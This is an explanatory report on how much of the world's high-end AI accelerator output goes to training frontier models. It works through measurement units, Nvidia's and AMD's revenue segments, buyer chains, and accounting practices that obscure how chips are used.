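# How much of the output of high-end AI accelerators goes to training frontier models

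## What exactly is being measured?

An AI accelerator is a processor built to do the arithmetic of artificial-intelligence models in parallel. The best known are the data-center graphics processing units (GPUs) designed by two American companies, Nvidia and AMD. Google designs its own accelerator, the TPU, and Amazon designs one called Trainium. Companies install these chips by the thousand in data centers and use them to make new AI models or run finished ones. The developers of the most capable general models are called frontier labs. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), a database from a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, covers five of them: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). A common defense of selling the chips depends on how much of the world's accelerator production goes into training these labs' models.

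### The mostly-benign claim

The defense is that most of what people do with the product is harmless or useful, so selling it is acceptable even if some buyers do harm with it. Similar arguments are made about other dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The arms-research institute SIPRI gives the example of a machine tool that can make both cooking pots and certain missile parts. For AI chips, NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a post against proposals for remote off-switches, lists CT scanners, DNA sequencers, air-traffic radar, self-driving cars, casino machines and game consoles among the systems that use its GPUs. In January 2025 NVIDIA objected that a planned American export rule would control technology already found in "mainstream gaming PCs and consumer hardware". Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Stanford class that a billion people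 have Nvidia GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons*. These statements all concern GPUs in general. A defense of selling top-end accelerators, the current data-center chips that fill large AI clusters, needs the narrower premise that most use of those chips is not the use people object to.

The argument calls some uses of accelerators "benign", and many critics would not include frontier training among them. Whether that training is unacceptably risky is in dispute. Huang calls fears of an existential threat from AI a "distraction", according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’* (Ruberry, 2026), while *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) starts from concern about that threat and treats access to advanced chips as a key lever for controlling AI development. Counting chips cannot settle this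 dispute, but the share that goes to frontier training is the same whoever is right. The remaining uses are not necessarily benign either. Tom's Hardware also mentions Chinese universities with close military ties that acquired servers containing Nvidia's A100 accelerators, a purchase that could worry an export official even if nobody trained a frontier model on them.

### What the chips do

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large collection of adjustable numbers called weights. To produce an output, a computer multiplies the input by these weights and adds up the results, layer after layer. Most of the multiplications within a layer do not depend on one another, so a chip that can do thousands at once finishes far sooner than a general-purpose processor that handles a few streams of instructions at a time. GPUs could already do this because drawing graphics requires it too. *Computing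 Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) traces the start of the deep-learning era, around 2010 to 2012, to researchers' first use of GPUs for training. Data-center accelerators now differ greatly from gaming cards. Each of Google's TPU7x chips has 192 gibibytes of fast memory, and a single pod connects up to 9,216 of them, according to Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)*.

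Training sets a model's weights. The model processes an example, and software measures how far the output is from the target and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. For a large language model, this cycle repeats over trillions of words in a long stage that developers call pre-training. Post-training follows and often includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and its weights change according to how well the attempts score. Inference means running a trained model to produce outputs without changing its weights. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation of a training run, but a popular product produces answers all day for millions of people.

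Training and inference rely mainly on the same multiplications, so one chip can usually do either. They also overlap, because a model in reinforcement learning generates attempts to be scored, and generating them is inference. Chip designers have still begun to specialize. In April 2026 Google presented two versions of its eighth-generation TPU, the 8t for large-scale pre-training and the 8i for post-training and serving users. But Gupta and Mugazambi (2026) write in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* that both "support the full AI lifecycle". Each chip is more efficient at the work it was designed for, though owners can also use it for the other's work.

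A sales record shows who bought an accelerator but not what it is used for, and monitoring the chip as it runs may not help much either. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists as an unanswered question whether anyone can reliably classify a workload as training, inference or non-AI from patterns of processor activity. Estimates of the training share therefore rely on what labs disclose, intentionally or not, about their capacity and spending.

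### Chips, dollars, speed or hours

The share of accelerator output that goes to training frontier models can depend heavily on whether output is measured in chips, computing speed or money. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) puts the rated speed of Amazon's Trainium2 at about 66% of that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. It also estimates that a Trainium2 costs Amazon roughly $4,000, against more than $20,000 for an H100. If a year's output consisted of 100 of each, Trainium2 would make up 50% of the chips, about 40% of the computing speed and, with the H100 at $20,000, about 17% of the money. A lab that ran only on Trainium2 would therefore have a share three times as large when measured in chips as when measured in dollars. The dollar figures also leave out the cost of the server, the network and the building.

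For comparing unlike chips, the most useful unit is the H100-equivalent, or H100e. Epoch AI's rule divides a chip's peak number of dense 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplies the ratio by the number of chips. "8-bit" refers to the length of the numbers in the calculation: shorter numbers are less precise but take less storage and less work, and AI developers have been moving toward them, as Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Hardware* notes. "Dense" means that the figure takes no credit for skipping over zeros. Google's seventh-generation TPU serves as Epoch AI's example. Google lists its peak at 4,614 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts the H100's at 1,979 trillion:

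4,614 ÷ 1,979 ≈ 2.3

One of these TPUs thus counts as about 2.3 H100e. For a chip that cannot do 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI uses its 16-bit speed. The choice between 8-bit and 16-bit speed seldom matters much, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, because a chip's peak speed usually doubles when the length of the numbers halves. For example, the TPU's 16-bit peak is 2,307 trillion operations per second and the H100's is roughly 989 trillion, which again gives a ratio of 2.3.

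Chips rarely reach their specified peak speed in real work, though. A chip sits idle while it waits for data from memory or from other chips, so memory size, memory bandwidth and the links between chips all matter, but the H100e leaves them all out. The H800, a variant of the H100, has the same peak speed but slower memory and slower connections. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) therefore assumes that developers get less of the peak out of it, between 15% and 35% in pre-training. Of Google's two newest chips, the 8i is designed for serving. It has only about 80% of the 8t's peak speed in 4-bit arithmetic, but a third more memory and about 1.3 times the memory bandwidth. A count by peak speed would rank the 8i below the 8t, even though the 8i is better for serving. If labs increasingly serve their users on hardware of this kind, H100e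 figures could understate how much of the world's useful capacity goes to inference.

Peak speeds also don't account for software fit. A model designed around one company's chips may run poorly on another's, according to Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking*. In inference tests, SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, found that the seventh-generation TPU delivered up to 50% more performance per dollar than Nvidia's B200 and B300, which peak speeds alone would not show.

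Hours of use would come closest to measuring what matters for the claim that these chips are mostly used for benign purposes, since that claim is about what people do with them. An H100 can't be used for anything else during an hour spent training. However, few companies publish such records, and even hours are ambiguous, because a research team can reserve a chip and leave it idle between experiments. In practice the choice is between H100e and dollars, both of which serve as approximations of hours.

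### A year's output and the installed stock

Output means the accelerators that companies produce and sell in a period. The installed stock is all the accelerators in operation on a given date. A seller defending this year's sales has to justify the output, but most of the evidence about labs is about the stock, typically capacity at the end of a year.

Frontier labs' share of the world's stock of AI computing power can differ from their share of new output, even when most of the stock is new. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the stock tripled during 2025, so about two-thirds of what existed at the end of the year was new. Suppose the stock grows from 100 to 300 H100e in a year, while the frontier labs' holdings grow from 20 to 90. The labs end the year with 30% of the stock, but they took 70 of the 200 new units, or 35% of the output. Whenever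 the labs expand faster than everyone else, their share of the stock understates their share of new chips.

A lab's share also depends on whether the total counts chips sold or chips running, because delivery and installation take time. Epoch AI estimates that chip sellers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. If chips start running three months after sale, only about 16 million H100e were running by then; if they take six months, about 12 million were. A lab running two million H100e would then have 10% of the total sold, but 12.5% of the total running with a three-month delay, or nearly 17% with a six-month delay. Excluding retired chips would widen the difference further, though probably not by much, since Epoch AI doesn't explicitly subtract them on the grounds that recent purchases far outweigh them.

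Output is also an imperfect measure of use because the buyer's purpose may change after the sale. xAI built its Colossus 1 data center in Memphis for its own models, but in 2026 it agreed to rent the whole site, about 300,000 H100e, to Anthropic. Anthropic is also a frontier lab, but the sales figures would have been the same if xAI had rented the site to a bank or a drug company.

### Three meanings of frontier training

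"Frontier training" can mean only the final training runs, the pre-training and post-training that produce a released model. Denain and Wu observe that people often mean this when they discuss the cost of training a frontier model or legal thresholds based on computing power. This definition is useful because it refers to an identifiable product. But before a lab can do a final run, it runs experiments at various scales, generates synthetic data (training material written by other models) and trains models it never releases. Development compute, which Epoch AI calls R&D compute, includes all this work as well as the final runs. Since the experiments exist to make the next frontier model possible, someone who objects to that model has little reason to accept the experiments.

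The broadest definition counts everything a frontier lab does with its chips as frontier training, including inference for paying customers. The reasons for using it are that customer revenue pays for the next round of training and that a lab can move chips from serving to research when it chooses. It may be a sound way to trace what the revenue funds, but it misdescribes what the chips are doing, since it would count a customer's request to translate a recipe as frontier training.

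A hypothetical example shows how much the definitions differ. A manufacturer sells 100 identical accelerators in a year. Frontier labs get the use of 40, and the other 60 go to uses such as advertising systems, smaller developers and scientific work. Of the labs' 40, 16 serve customers and 24 do development work, including 4 that carry out final training runs. Frontier training takes 4% of the output if it means only final training runs, 24% if it means all development work, and 40% if it means everything the labs use. If the labs had 70 of the 100 chips and divided them in the same proportions, those figures would be 7%, 42% and 70%.

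| Meaning of "frontier training" | Labs use 40 of 100 chips | Labs use 70 of 100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs only | 4% | 7% |
| All development compute | 24% | 42% |
| Everything a frontier lab does | 40% | 70% |

If the labs have 40 of the chips, most of the output goes elsewhere under any of the meanings. If they have 70, most chips still do something other than frontier training if the term means final runs or development, but not if it covers everything the labs use chips for.

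It is not always clear which chips to count as a lab's. Microsoft, Amazon and Google run OpenAI's or Anthropic's models for their own cloud customers, and whether those chips are included may change the lab's total by 10 to 25%, according to Epoch AI. At Google and Meta, frontier research is hard to separate from work on the ordinary business. The choice of labs also affects the measurement. Epoch AI regards the leading Chinese developers as part of the frontier in principle but started with the largest American ones, partly because it knows them better.

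Any real-world estimate has to follow the same steps as the invented one, multiplying the labs' share of the chips by the fraction that goes to development or to final runs. Epoch AI measures the labs' capacity in H100e, but the best evidence on final runs, from Denain and Wu, is in dollars, so multiplying them assumes that a dollar buys about the same capacity in each activity. Even then, the result is a share of capacity, not of calculations performed. Experiments fail, wait and need debugging, whereas engineers tune a final run to keep the hardware busy, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the calculations than of the spending.

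## How much of Nvidia's and AMD's revenue comes from data centers, and how much from gaming?

Data centers supplied about 93% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter that ended in October 2026, and about 64% of AMD's in its third quarter. Gaming supplied 6% of AMD's revenue and at most about 7% of Nvidia's, which stopped publishing a gaming figure in 2026. Gamers probably still buy most of the two companies' chips, so a defense of GPUs in general can cite gaming as a large and harmless use, although it now brings in little of the revenue.

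### Nvidia's move from gaming to data centers

Nvidia started out making graphics chips for personal computers, and gaming was still its largest business in fiscal 2022, with revenue of about $12.5 billion against $10.6 billion from data centers. Nvidia's fiscal year ends on the last Sunday in January, so fiscal 2022 covered most of calendar 2021. In fiscal 2023 gaming revenue fell to about $9.1 billion while data-center revenue rose to $15.0 billion, and data centers have led every year since. OpenAI released ChatGPT only two months before fiscal 2023 ended, so data centers overtook gaming before most of the spending on generative AI began.

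Gaming then recovered, but data centers grew far faster. According to NVIDIA (2026), gaming revenue rose 41% in fiscal 2026 to a record $16.0 billion, while data centers brought in $193.7 billion of the $215.9 billion total. Since fiscal 2023, gaming revenue had grown by about three-quarters and data-center revenue almost thirteenfold, so gaming's share of the total had dropped to about 7%.

The quarterly figures show the same trend continuing. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

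| Quarter ended | Total | Data center | Everything else | Of which gaming | Data-center share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 57.0 | 51.2 | 5.8 | 4.3 | 90% |
| January 2026 | 68.1 | 62.3 | 5.8 | 3.7 | 91% |
| April 2026 | 81.6 | 75.2 | 6.4 | not reported | 92% |
| July 2026 | 96.2 | 89.0 | 7.2 | not reported | 93% |
| October 2026 | 115.8 | 107.6 | 8.2 | not reported | 93% |

The $4.3 billion for gaming in the first row comes from TweakTown's *NVIDIA's GeForce RTX and RTX AI PC revenue hits $4.3 billion*. The last row comes from the results Nvidia announced on November 17, 2026. Gaming made up 7.5% of revenue in the quarter to October 2025 and 5.4% in the next quarter. Nvidia attributed the fall in gaming sales to inventories returning to normal after strong holiday demand.

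A longer series from NVIDIA starts with the quarter that ended in April 2024, when revenue from outside data centers was $3.5 billion, or 13% of the total. By October 2026 that revenue had more than doubled to about $8.2 billion, but its share of the total had fallen by almost half.

### Gaming inside Edge Computing

Nvidia used to divide its revenue among five markets: data center, gaming, professional visualization (mostly workstations for designers and engineers), automotive, and a small amount of other sales to equipment makers. In the first quarter of fiscal 2027, which ended on April 26, 2026, it replaced these with two categories, Data Center and Edge Computing. Edge Computing covers PCs, game consoles, workstations, robots, cars and "AI-RAN" base stations (mobile-phone masts with built-in AI hardware), according to NVIDIA's quarterly report, *Form 10-Q* (2026). Nvidia said the new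 categories better reflect what drives its growth. It also began to split Data Center revenue by type of customer.

When Nvidia recast its older results into the new categories, the data-center totals for the quarters to October 2025 and January 2026 did not change, so Edge Computing is the sum of the other four markets. For the quarter to October 2025, NVIDIA (2025) reported $760 million from professional visualization and $592 million from automotive. Adding $4.3 billion from gaming gives about $5.65 billion, compared with $5.79 billion for the recast Edge Computing category. The difference of about $140 million is roughly what one would expect from the fourth market, which is small.

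Gaming revenue today can thus be no higher than the whole of Edge Computing:

8.2 ÷ 115.8 ≈ 7%

The true figure must be lower, because Nvidia also sold products for workstations, cars and robots. Gaming made up 74% of the recast Edge Computing total in the quarter to October 2025 and 64% in the quarter to January 2026. If its share is still in that range, gaming brought in between $5.2 billion and $6.1 billion in the latest quarter, or roughly 5% of Nvidia's revenue. It may well have brought in less, since Nvidia attributed the growth of Edge Computing in early 2026 to workstations and said expensive memory was holding back demand for consumer PCs.

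Even Nvidia's old gaming category covered slightly more than gaming. Nvidia reported it under the heading "Gaming and AI PC", and some people buy cards from GeForce, its gaming brand, to run AI models at home.

The 10-Q also reports Graphics revenue, which people could easily mistake for gaming revenue. Graphics is one of Nvidia's two operating segments for accounting purposes, alongside Compute & Networking, and consists of GeForce chips for gaming and PCs and RTX chips for professional workstations. In the quarter to April 2026, Graphics revenue was $7.07 billion, or 8.7% of the total, while Edge Computing revenue was $6.37 billion, or 7.8%. It seems odd at first that Graphics is larger, because Edge Computing includes automotive sales and Graphics does not.

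Nvidia's two revenue breakdowns must classify some sales differently. Compute & Networking includes both the data-center platforms and the automotive business, yet its revenue of $74.55 billion was smaller than Data Center revenue alone, at $75.25 billion. At least $0.7 billion must therefore have counted as Graphics in one breakdown and as Data Center in the other. If automotive sales were around $0.6 billion, as in the last quarter for which Nvidia reported them separately, the overlap was nearer $1.3 billion. It most likely comes from professional RTX cards that customers put into servers, though Nvidia does not itemize the amount. Using the Graphics segment as a stand-in for gaming would include these sales too, so Edge Computing gives a tighter upper limit on gaming revenue.

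### AMD's segments

AMD is a much smaller seller of accelerators than Nvidia, and its business is more mixed. In the third quarter of 2026, its Data Center segment brought in $8.55 billion, or 63.9% of its $13.38 billion revenue (Blackwood 2026, *AMD reports third-quarter revenue of $13.4 billion, up 45% Y-Y*). Processors for PCs, which AMD calls its client business, brought in $2.95 billion, or 22%. Gaming brought in $773 million, or 5.8%, and the remaining 8% came from chips embedded in other equipment.

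AMD's gaming revenue fell 40% from a year earlier in the third quarter of 2026, which the company attributed mainly to weaker sales of graphics products and of semi-custom chips, the kind it designs for game consoles (凤凰网科技, *AMD第三季度营收133.8亿美元同比增45%，数据中心营收增97%*, 2026). Over the same year, data center revenue nearly doubled, rising from 47% of AMD's total to 64%. AMD expects that share to pass 80% in 2027 (EconoTimes, *AMD Projects Data Center Above 80% of Revenue in 2027*, 2026), which would bring it close to Nvidia's 87% in early 2024.

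AMD's Data Center segment combines Instinct, its line of AI accelerators, with EPYC, its general-purpose server processors, so it is less focused on accelerators than Nvidia's. EPYC chips can do work unrelated to AI, such as running a bank's database or a shop's website.

AMD does not publish Instinct's revenue. On the call about AMD's third-quarter results, chief executive Lisa Su described record growth in Instinct revenue, but *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026) gives no dollar amount. AMD did disclose a small part of Instinct's revenue for the last quarter of 2025, about $390 million from sales of one model, the MI308, to China. AMD's Data Center revenue in that quarter was $5.4 billion.

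Outside analysts have filled the gap with forecasts. In March 2026 S&P Global (2026) reported that analysts expected $15 billion of revenue from AMD's data-center GPUs during 2026, up 114% on the year before. They also expected the whole segment to earn an operating profit of about $9.4 billion at a margin of 31%. Dividing the profit by the margin implies segment revenue of about $30 billion:

9.4 ÷ 0.31 ≈ 30

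On those forecasts, Instinct would supply about half of AMD's data-center revenue in 2026. At that share, Instinct would account for about $4.3 billion of the third quarter's $8.55 billion in data-center revenue, or about a third of AMD's total revenue.

The real figure for that quarter was probably lower. Su said that server sales to both cloud companies and other businesses had more than doubled, while the whole segment grew 97%. The rest of the segment, mostly Instinct, must therefore have grown more slowly than the server processors. AMD had also just begun shipping its newest accelerator, the MI455X, in volume, so forecasts for the year put much of Instinct's revenue in the final quarter.

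Instinct's share of AMD's revenue should rise in 2027. Su called an estimate of roughly $30 billion in Instinct revenue for that year "probably too low" (Wang, 2026, *AMD says US$30 billion estimate for 2027 Instinct revenue may be too low*). By then, AMD's accelerator revenue will also include sales of other hardware. The company has begun to sell Helios, a complete rack of servers, and its data-center AI business will now include rack components sold to the manufacturers that assemble these systems (Morgan, 2026, *AMD Catches The Agentic AI Wave And Will Ride It Up Masterfully*).

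Some, but not all, EPYC sales are tied to AI. Su attributed part of the demand to cloud companies adding capacity for AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks and need ordinary processors to run the software they use. OpenAI has also chosen EPYC chips to manage the servers that hold its first custom accelerators.

This uncertainty makes little difference to the two companies' combined figures. Their latest quarters, which cover nearly the same months, total $129 billion in revenue, 90% of it from data centers. Counting only half of AMD's data-center segment lowers that share to 87%. Nvidia's data-center revenue alone is 83% of the combined total and more than twelve times AMD's. Gaming is again at most about 7%.

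### Dollars against units

Gaming makes up a smaller share of revenue than of chips sold. Our World in Data's *NVIDIA's quarterly revenue by market segment* (2025) warns that its data don't show how profitable each segment is or how many units it sells. *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026) reports that Nvidia gave neither a shipment count nor an average price for its newest rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72. Estimating how many data center and gaming chips are sold therefore requires guessing their prices.

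Nvidia's unit sales can be estimated for the quarter to October 2025, because its revenues from gaming and from data-center computing hardware are both known. Data-center computing hardware brought in $43.0 billion, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%*. If Nvidia received $30,000 for each accelerator, close to the $30,926 that analysts expect AMD to charge on average for its MI400 series, and $500 for each gaming chip, it sold about 1.4 million accelerators and 8.6 million gaming chips. Gaming chips would then have made up 86% of the units and 9% of their combined revenue.

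The exact prices hardly affect the conclusion. Computing revenue was ten times gaming revenue, so gaming chips outnumber accelerators as long as an accelerator costs more than ten times as much as a gaming chip. At $30,000 per accelerator, Nvidia would have to receive $3,000 for the average gaming chip for the two numbers to be equal. At $1,000 per gaming chip, gaming would still have 75% of the units. Some of the computing revenue also paid for ordinary processors and other parts of complete systems, so the number of accelerators was probably lower than this calculation suggests.

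Jensen Huang has said that a billion people have Nvidia GPUs. Gaming is still very large by number of users, even if it makes up 5% of Nvidia's revenue. But counting chips is a poor guide to where the computing power goes, because it gives a card in a student's PC the same weight as an accelerator in a cluster of 100,000.

Nvidia also keeps more of each dollar that a data center spends. In the quarter to April 2026, Compute & Networking had an operating profit of 72 cents per dollar of revenue and Graphics had 42 cents. The two segments can be compared by revenue, by cost or by profit:

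| Measure, quarter to April 2026 | Compute & Networking | Graphics |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 91% | 9% |
| Costs assigned to the segment | 84% | 16% |
| Operating profit | 95% | 5% |

Graphics thus looks almost twice as large by cost as by revenue. Costs are only a rough measure of how much Nvidia produces, because they include shared engineering expenses that the company divides between the segments by its own rules. Gross margin, the share of the price left after the direct cost of the product, avoids most of that problem. S&P Global (2026) put it at about 58% for Nvidia's gaming products in the quarter to July 2026, compared with 75% for the company as a whole. Goods that cost $100 to produce would sell for about $240 at the gaming margin and $400 at the company's average. Some of the gap between the data-center and gaming shares of revenue therefore comes from pricing power rather than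 the amount of hardware sold.

AMD has a similar gap. Its Data Center segment had an operating margin of about 34% in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 15% for client and gaming combined.

Data-center revenue also overstates accelerator sales because it includes networking equipment. Of Nvidia's $51.2 billion in data-center revenue in the quarter to October 2025, $8.2 billion, or 16%, came from switches, cables and other equipment that connects the chips. Excluding networking raises gaming's share of Nvidia's revenue only from 7.5% to 8.8%. The exclusion makes sense for counting chips, but less so for judging what Nvidia's business depends on, because most of this equipment is used to make accelerators work together.

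None of these corrections brings gaming back to anything like half of Nvidia's business in money. Only a count of units does that.

### What "data center" leaves open

Customers can use data-center chips for almost any kind of computing. The data-center news in Nvidia's results has included partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic, but also a drug-discovery laboratory with the pharmaceutical company Lilly, a set of weather models, and a supercomputer for the US Department of Energy with 100,000 Blackwell GPUs. Data-center revenue includes all of these, so the 93% cannot serve as an estimate of the share of chips used for frontier training, or even of the share that goes to the labs.

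The remaining 7% also includes products used for AI. Before the reporting change, Nvidia presented its DGX Spark, a desktop machine for AI developers, as part of professional visualization, which is now in Edge Computing. It also advertised a new workstation card as suitable for larger models and AI agents, and promoted gaming cards partly on how fast they run language models on a PC. These products are far from the scale of a frontier cluster, but some buyers may use them for AI research, while some accelerators may be used for other work, such as weather forecasting.

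Neither company's accounts divide accelerator sales by use. Blackwood points out that Nvidia doesn't report training and inference revenue separately, and Su said only that customers were installing more Instinct chips for both. But Su told analysts that AMD plans closely enough with customers to know which data centers its GPUs are going to. She was answering a question about whether customers would have the financing and land for the data centers they plan to fill with AMD hardware in 2027.

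## Who buys the accelerators, and how do the buyers' accounts record them?

A little more than half of Nvidia's data-center revenue comes from hyperscalers, the largest cloud and consumer internet companies. The rest comes from AI clouds, whose main business is renting out accelerators, and from other companies and governments. Frontier labs rent much of their capacity from hyperscalers and AI clouds, so the company that owns a chip often doesn't decide what it computes, and its accounts contain little information about how the chip is used.

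### One accelerator in five sets of accounts

Suppose Nvidia sells one accelerator for $30,000 to a company that builds servers. The server maker installs it in a rack with ordinary processors, memory and networking, and sells the rack to an AI cloud for $42,000 per accelerator. The AI cloud rents the accelerator to a hyperscaler for $2 an hour, or $17,520 for a full year. The hyperscaler rents it to a frontier lab for $2.50 an hour, or $21,900 for a full year. The lab uses 60% of the hours for experiments and training and 40% for serving customers. The prices and hours are invented, but each company would record its part roughly as follows.

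| Company | Entries in the first year | What they reveal about use |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $30,000 of revenue | The type of customer |
| Server maker | $42,000 of revenue, less the cost of parts | Nothing |
| AI cloud | An asset of $42,000, $7,000 of depreciation, $17,520 of revenue | Perhaps the name of a large tenant |
| Hyperscaler | $17,520 of rental cost, $21,900 of revenue | Perhaps the name of a large tenant |
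| Lab | $13,140 of research and development, $8,760 of cost of revenue | A rough division between development and serving |

The four sellers together report more than $111,000 of revenue from one $30,000 chip, so adding up different companies' AI revenue counts the same hardware several times. Only the lab has any reason to separate training from serving.

Real chains can be this long. CoreWeave, one of the largest AI clouds, disclosed when it went public in 2025 that 62% of its 2024 revenue came from Microsoft. Chains can also be much shorter. NVIDIA lists AI model makers among its direct customers, alongside server makers, distributors and cloud companies. Google and Meta own both their data centers and their labs, so there is no rental for an outside company to record.

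### Nvidia's largest direct customers

Nvidia distinguishes direct customers, which buy from it, from indirect customers, which buy its products through a direct customer. It reports the share of revenue from each of its largest direct customers without naming them. In the quarter to April 2026, three of them accounted for 21%, 17% and 16% of revenue, or about $44 billion in total. Fortune (2025) reported that the top two customers' share of revenue rose from 25% in the quarter to July 2024 to 39% in the same quarter of 2025. For fiscal 2026, Nvidia reported that its largest direct customer accounted for 22% of revenue, or about $47 billion.

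One might expect the biggest direct customers to be the biggest users of AI, but the next quarter's figures suggest otherwise. In its report for the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia (2026) listed only one direct customer above the 10% reporting threshold, at 16%. It also gave shares for the half-year as a whole: 16%, 15% and 13%. These figures are enough to show that the customer at 16% in the second quarter was not the one that had been at 21% in the first. If it had been, its purchases for the half-year would have been about

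0.21 × 81.6 + 0.16 × 96.2 ≈ $32.5 billion

That is 18% of the half-year's revenue of $177.8 billion, more than the largest share Nvidia reported. So the first quarter's top customer must have cut its purchases from about $17 billion to less than $9.6 billion in the second quarter.

Demand for data-center chips did not fall in those months, and Nvidia's revenue from hyperscalers rose 13% over the previous quarter. Revenue from direct customers headquartered in Taiwan more than doubled, from $12.0 billion to $27.0 billion, while revenue from those headquartered in the United States fell slightly. Many of the companies that assemble servers for others are based in Taiwan, so a likely explanation is that more of the same buyers' orders went through them.

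Nvidia's revenue by country is also a poor guide to who uses the chips, because it is based on where the direct customer has its headquarters. Customers based in China, including Hong Kong, accounted for $7.9 billion of the quarter's revenue. Yet Hopper chips shipped to China made up less than 1% of data-center revenue, or under $0.9 billion. Hopper is the older data-center generation that includes the H100 and H200. The rest of the $7.9 billion could be gaming chips and other products, or hardware that companies based in China bought for use elsewhere.

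Nvidia also estimates what its indirect customers buy, using purchase orders, product specifications and its own sales data. It says some of them each account for 10% or more of its revenue, but doesn't give their number or their shares. Nvidia's reports for the quarters to April and July both say that one "AI research and deployment company" contributed a meaningful amount of revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers, but neither gives the amount. Nvidia doesn't name the company, though OpenAI describes itself in those words. This is the closest Nvidia comes in its accounts to acknowledging how much one lab matters to its sales, and it doesn't separate the computing the lab used for training from the computing it used to run its service.

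### Hyperscalers and everyone else

In Nvidia's new breakdown of data-center revenue, "Hyperscale" covers public clouds and the largest consumer internet companies. "AI Clouds, Industrial, & Enterprise" covers the rest, including governments that buy their own AI capacity. The table combines the series Nvidia published up to July 2026 with the October figures from secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of Nvidia's regulatory filing. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

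| Quarter ended | Hyperscale | AI Clouds, Industrial, & Enterprise | Hyperscale share |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 10.9 | 11.6 | 48% |
| July 2024 | 13.4 | 12.9 | 51% |
| October 2024 | 15.6 | 15.1 | 51% |
| January 2025 | 19.9 | 15.6 | 56% |
| April 2025 | 22.3 | 16.9 | 57% |
| July 2025 | 24.2 | 16.9 | 59% |
| October 2025 | 35.1 | 16.1 | 69% |
| January 2026 | 42.2 | 20.1 | 68% |
| April 2026 | 43.1 | 32.2 | 57% |
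| July 2026 | 48.7 | 40.3 | 55% |
| October 2026 | 60.1 | 47.5 | 56% |

Through most of 2025 nearly all the growth came from hyperscalers. Sales to everyone else stayed at about $16 billion or $17 billion a quarter, then almost tripled in the year to October 2026. Some of that increase probably reflects the spread of accelerators to ordinary businesses, but Nvidia attributes it to "AI natives" (companies built around AI) and hyperscalers that rent from AI clouds, as well as to enterprises and governments. When Microsoft rents a cluster from CoreWeave, Nvidia counts its sale under AI clouds even if OpenAI ends up using the chips. Frontier labs can be the end users of chips sold in both categories, so neither category measures how much the labs use.

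The boundary between the categories also changes. Nvidia first reported Hyperscale revenue of $37.9 billion for the quarter to April 2026, almost exactly half of its data-center revenue. Three months later it moved one company into Hyperscale from the other category, citing a change in that company's business model, and restated the earlier quarters. This reclassification alone raised Hyperscale revenue for the April quarter to $43.1 billion, or 57% of data-center revenue.

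The restatement changed the categories' apparent growth even more than their size. Between the January and April quarters, Hyperscale revenue grew 12% on the original figures but only 2% on the restated ones, while growth in the other category rose from 31% to 60% with the restatement. Estrada (2026) reported in August that Nvidia's finance chief put customers other than hyperscalers at about half of the data-center business, but under the new classification they made up 45% of it in the quarter to July.

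Subtracting the old figures from the new ones puts the purchases of the company that moved at about $4.7 billion in the quarter to April 2025, $8.4 billion in the quarter to January 2026 and $5.2 billion in the quarter to April 2026. At their peak, these purchases made up 12% of Nvidia's total revenue. Nvidia does not name the company. SpaceXAI would fit the description because it rents Colossus 1 to Anthropic, but the description could also fit others. If it was SpaceXAI, a frontier lab's own purchases now count as Hyperscale.

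According to secwatch.observer, Nvidia was shipping its Vera Rubin racks, its newest hardware, in November 2026 to CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft's Azure, Oracle's cloud and Nebius. All five rent computing power to other companies, so knowing the customers isn't enough to tell who uses the racks.

### Capital expenditure, depreciation and leases

A company that buys accelerators records the price as capital expenditure, which is money spent on assets that last for years. Capital expenditure also pays for land, buildings, power equipment, ordinary servers and, at Amazon, warehouses. Microsoft gave a partial breakdown in January 2026, when it told investors that about two-thirds of its $37.5 billion of capital expenditure in the latest quarter had gone to short-lived assets, mainly GPUs and ordinary processors. That would put its spending on accelerators for all purposes at no more than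 about $25 billion that quarter.

The owner spreads the cost of an accelerator over its expected useful life, and the part charged against each year's profit is depreciation. At $42,000 per accelerator, depreciation is $7,000 a year over six years or $8,400 a year over five. In 2025 Amazon shortened the useful life it assumes for some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its assumption to five and a half. Two companies that own identical chips can therefore report different yearly costs, so using depreciation to compare their AI spending would partly measure the difference in these assumptions.

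Buyers' spending is also hard to match to Nvidia's sales because hardware can appear in Nvidia's revenue well before the payment appears in the buyer's cash flow. Payment is usually due soon after delivery, but Nvidia gives some customers with strong credit ratings between 90 days and a year to pay for large projects. Customers owed Nvidia $38.5 billion in January 2026 and $63.1 billion in July.

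A company that rents capacity may not record capital expenditure. Under American accounting rules, a contract that gives the customer control of particular equipment or a particular building for a fixed period is a lease, and the customer records an asset and a debt when the lease begins. If the supplier can choose which machines to use, the contract is normally for a service, and the customer records only an expense as it uses the capacity. Two labs that use the same number of chips on similar terms could therefore have very different balance sheets.

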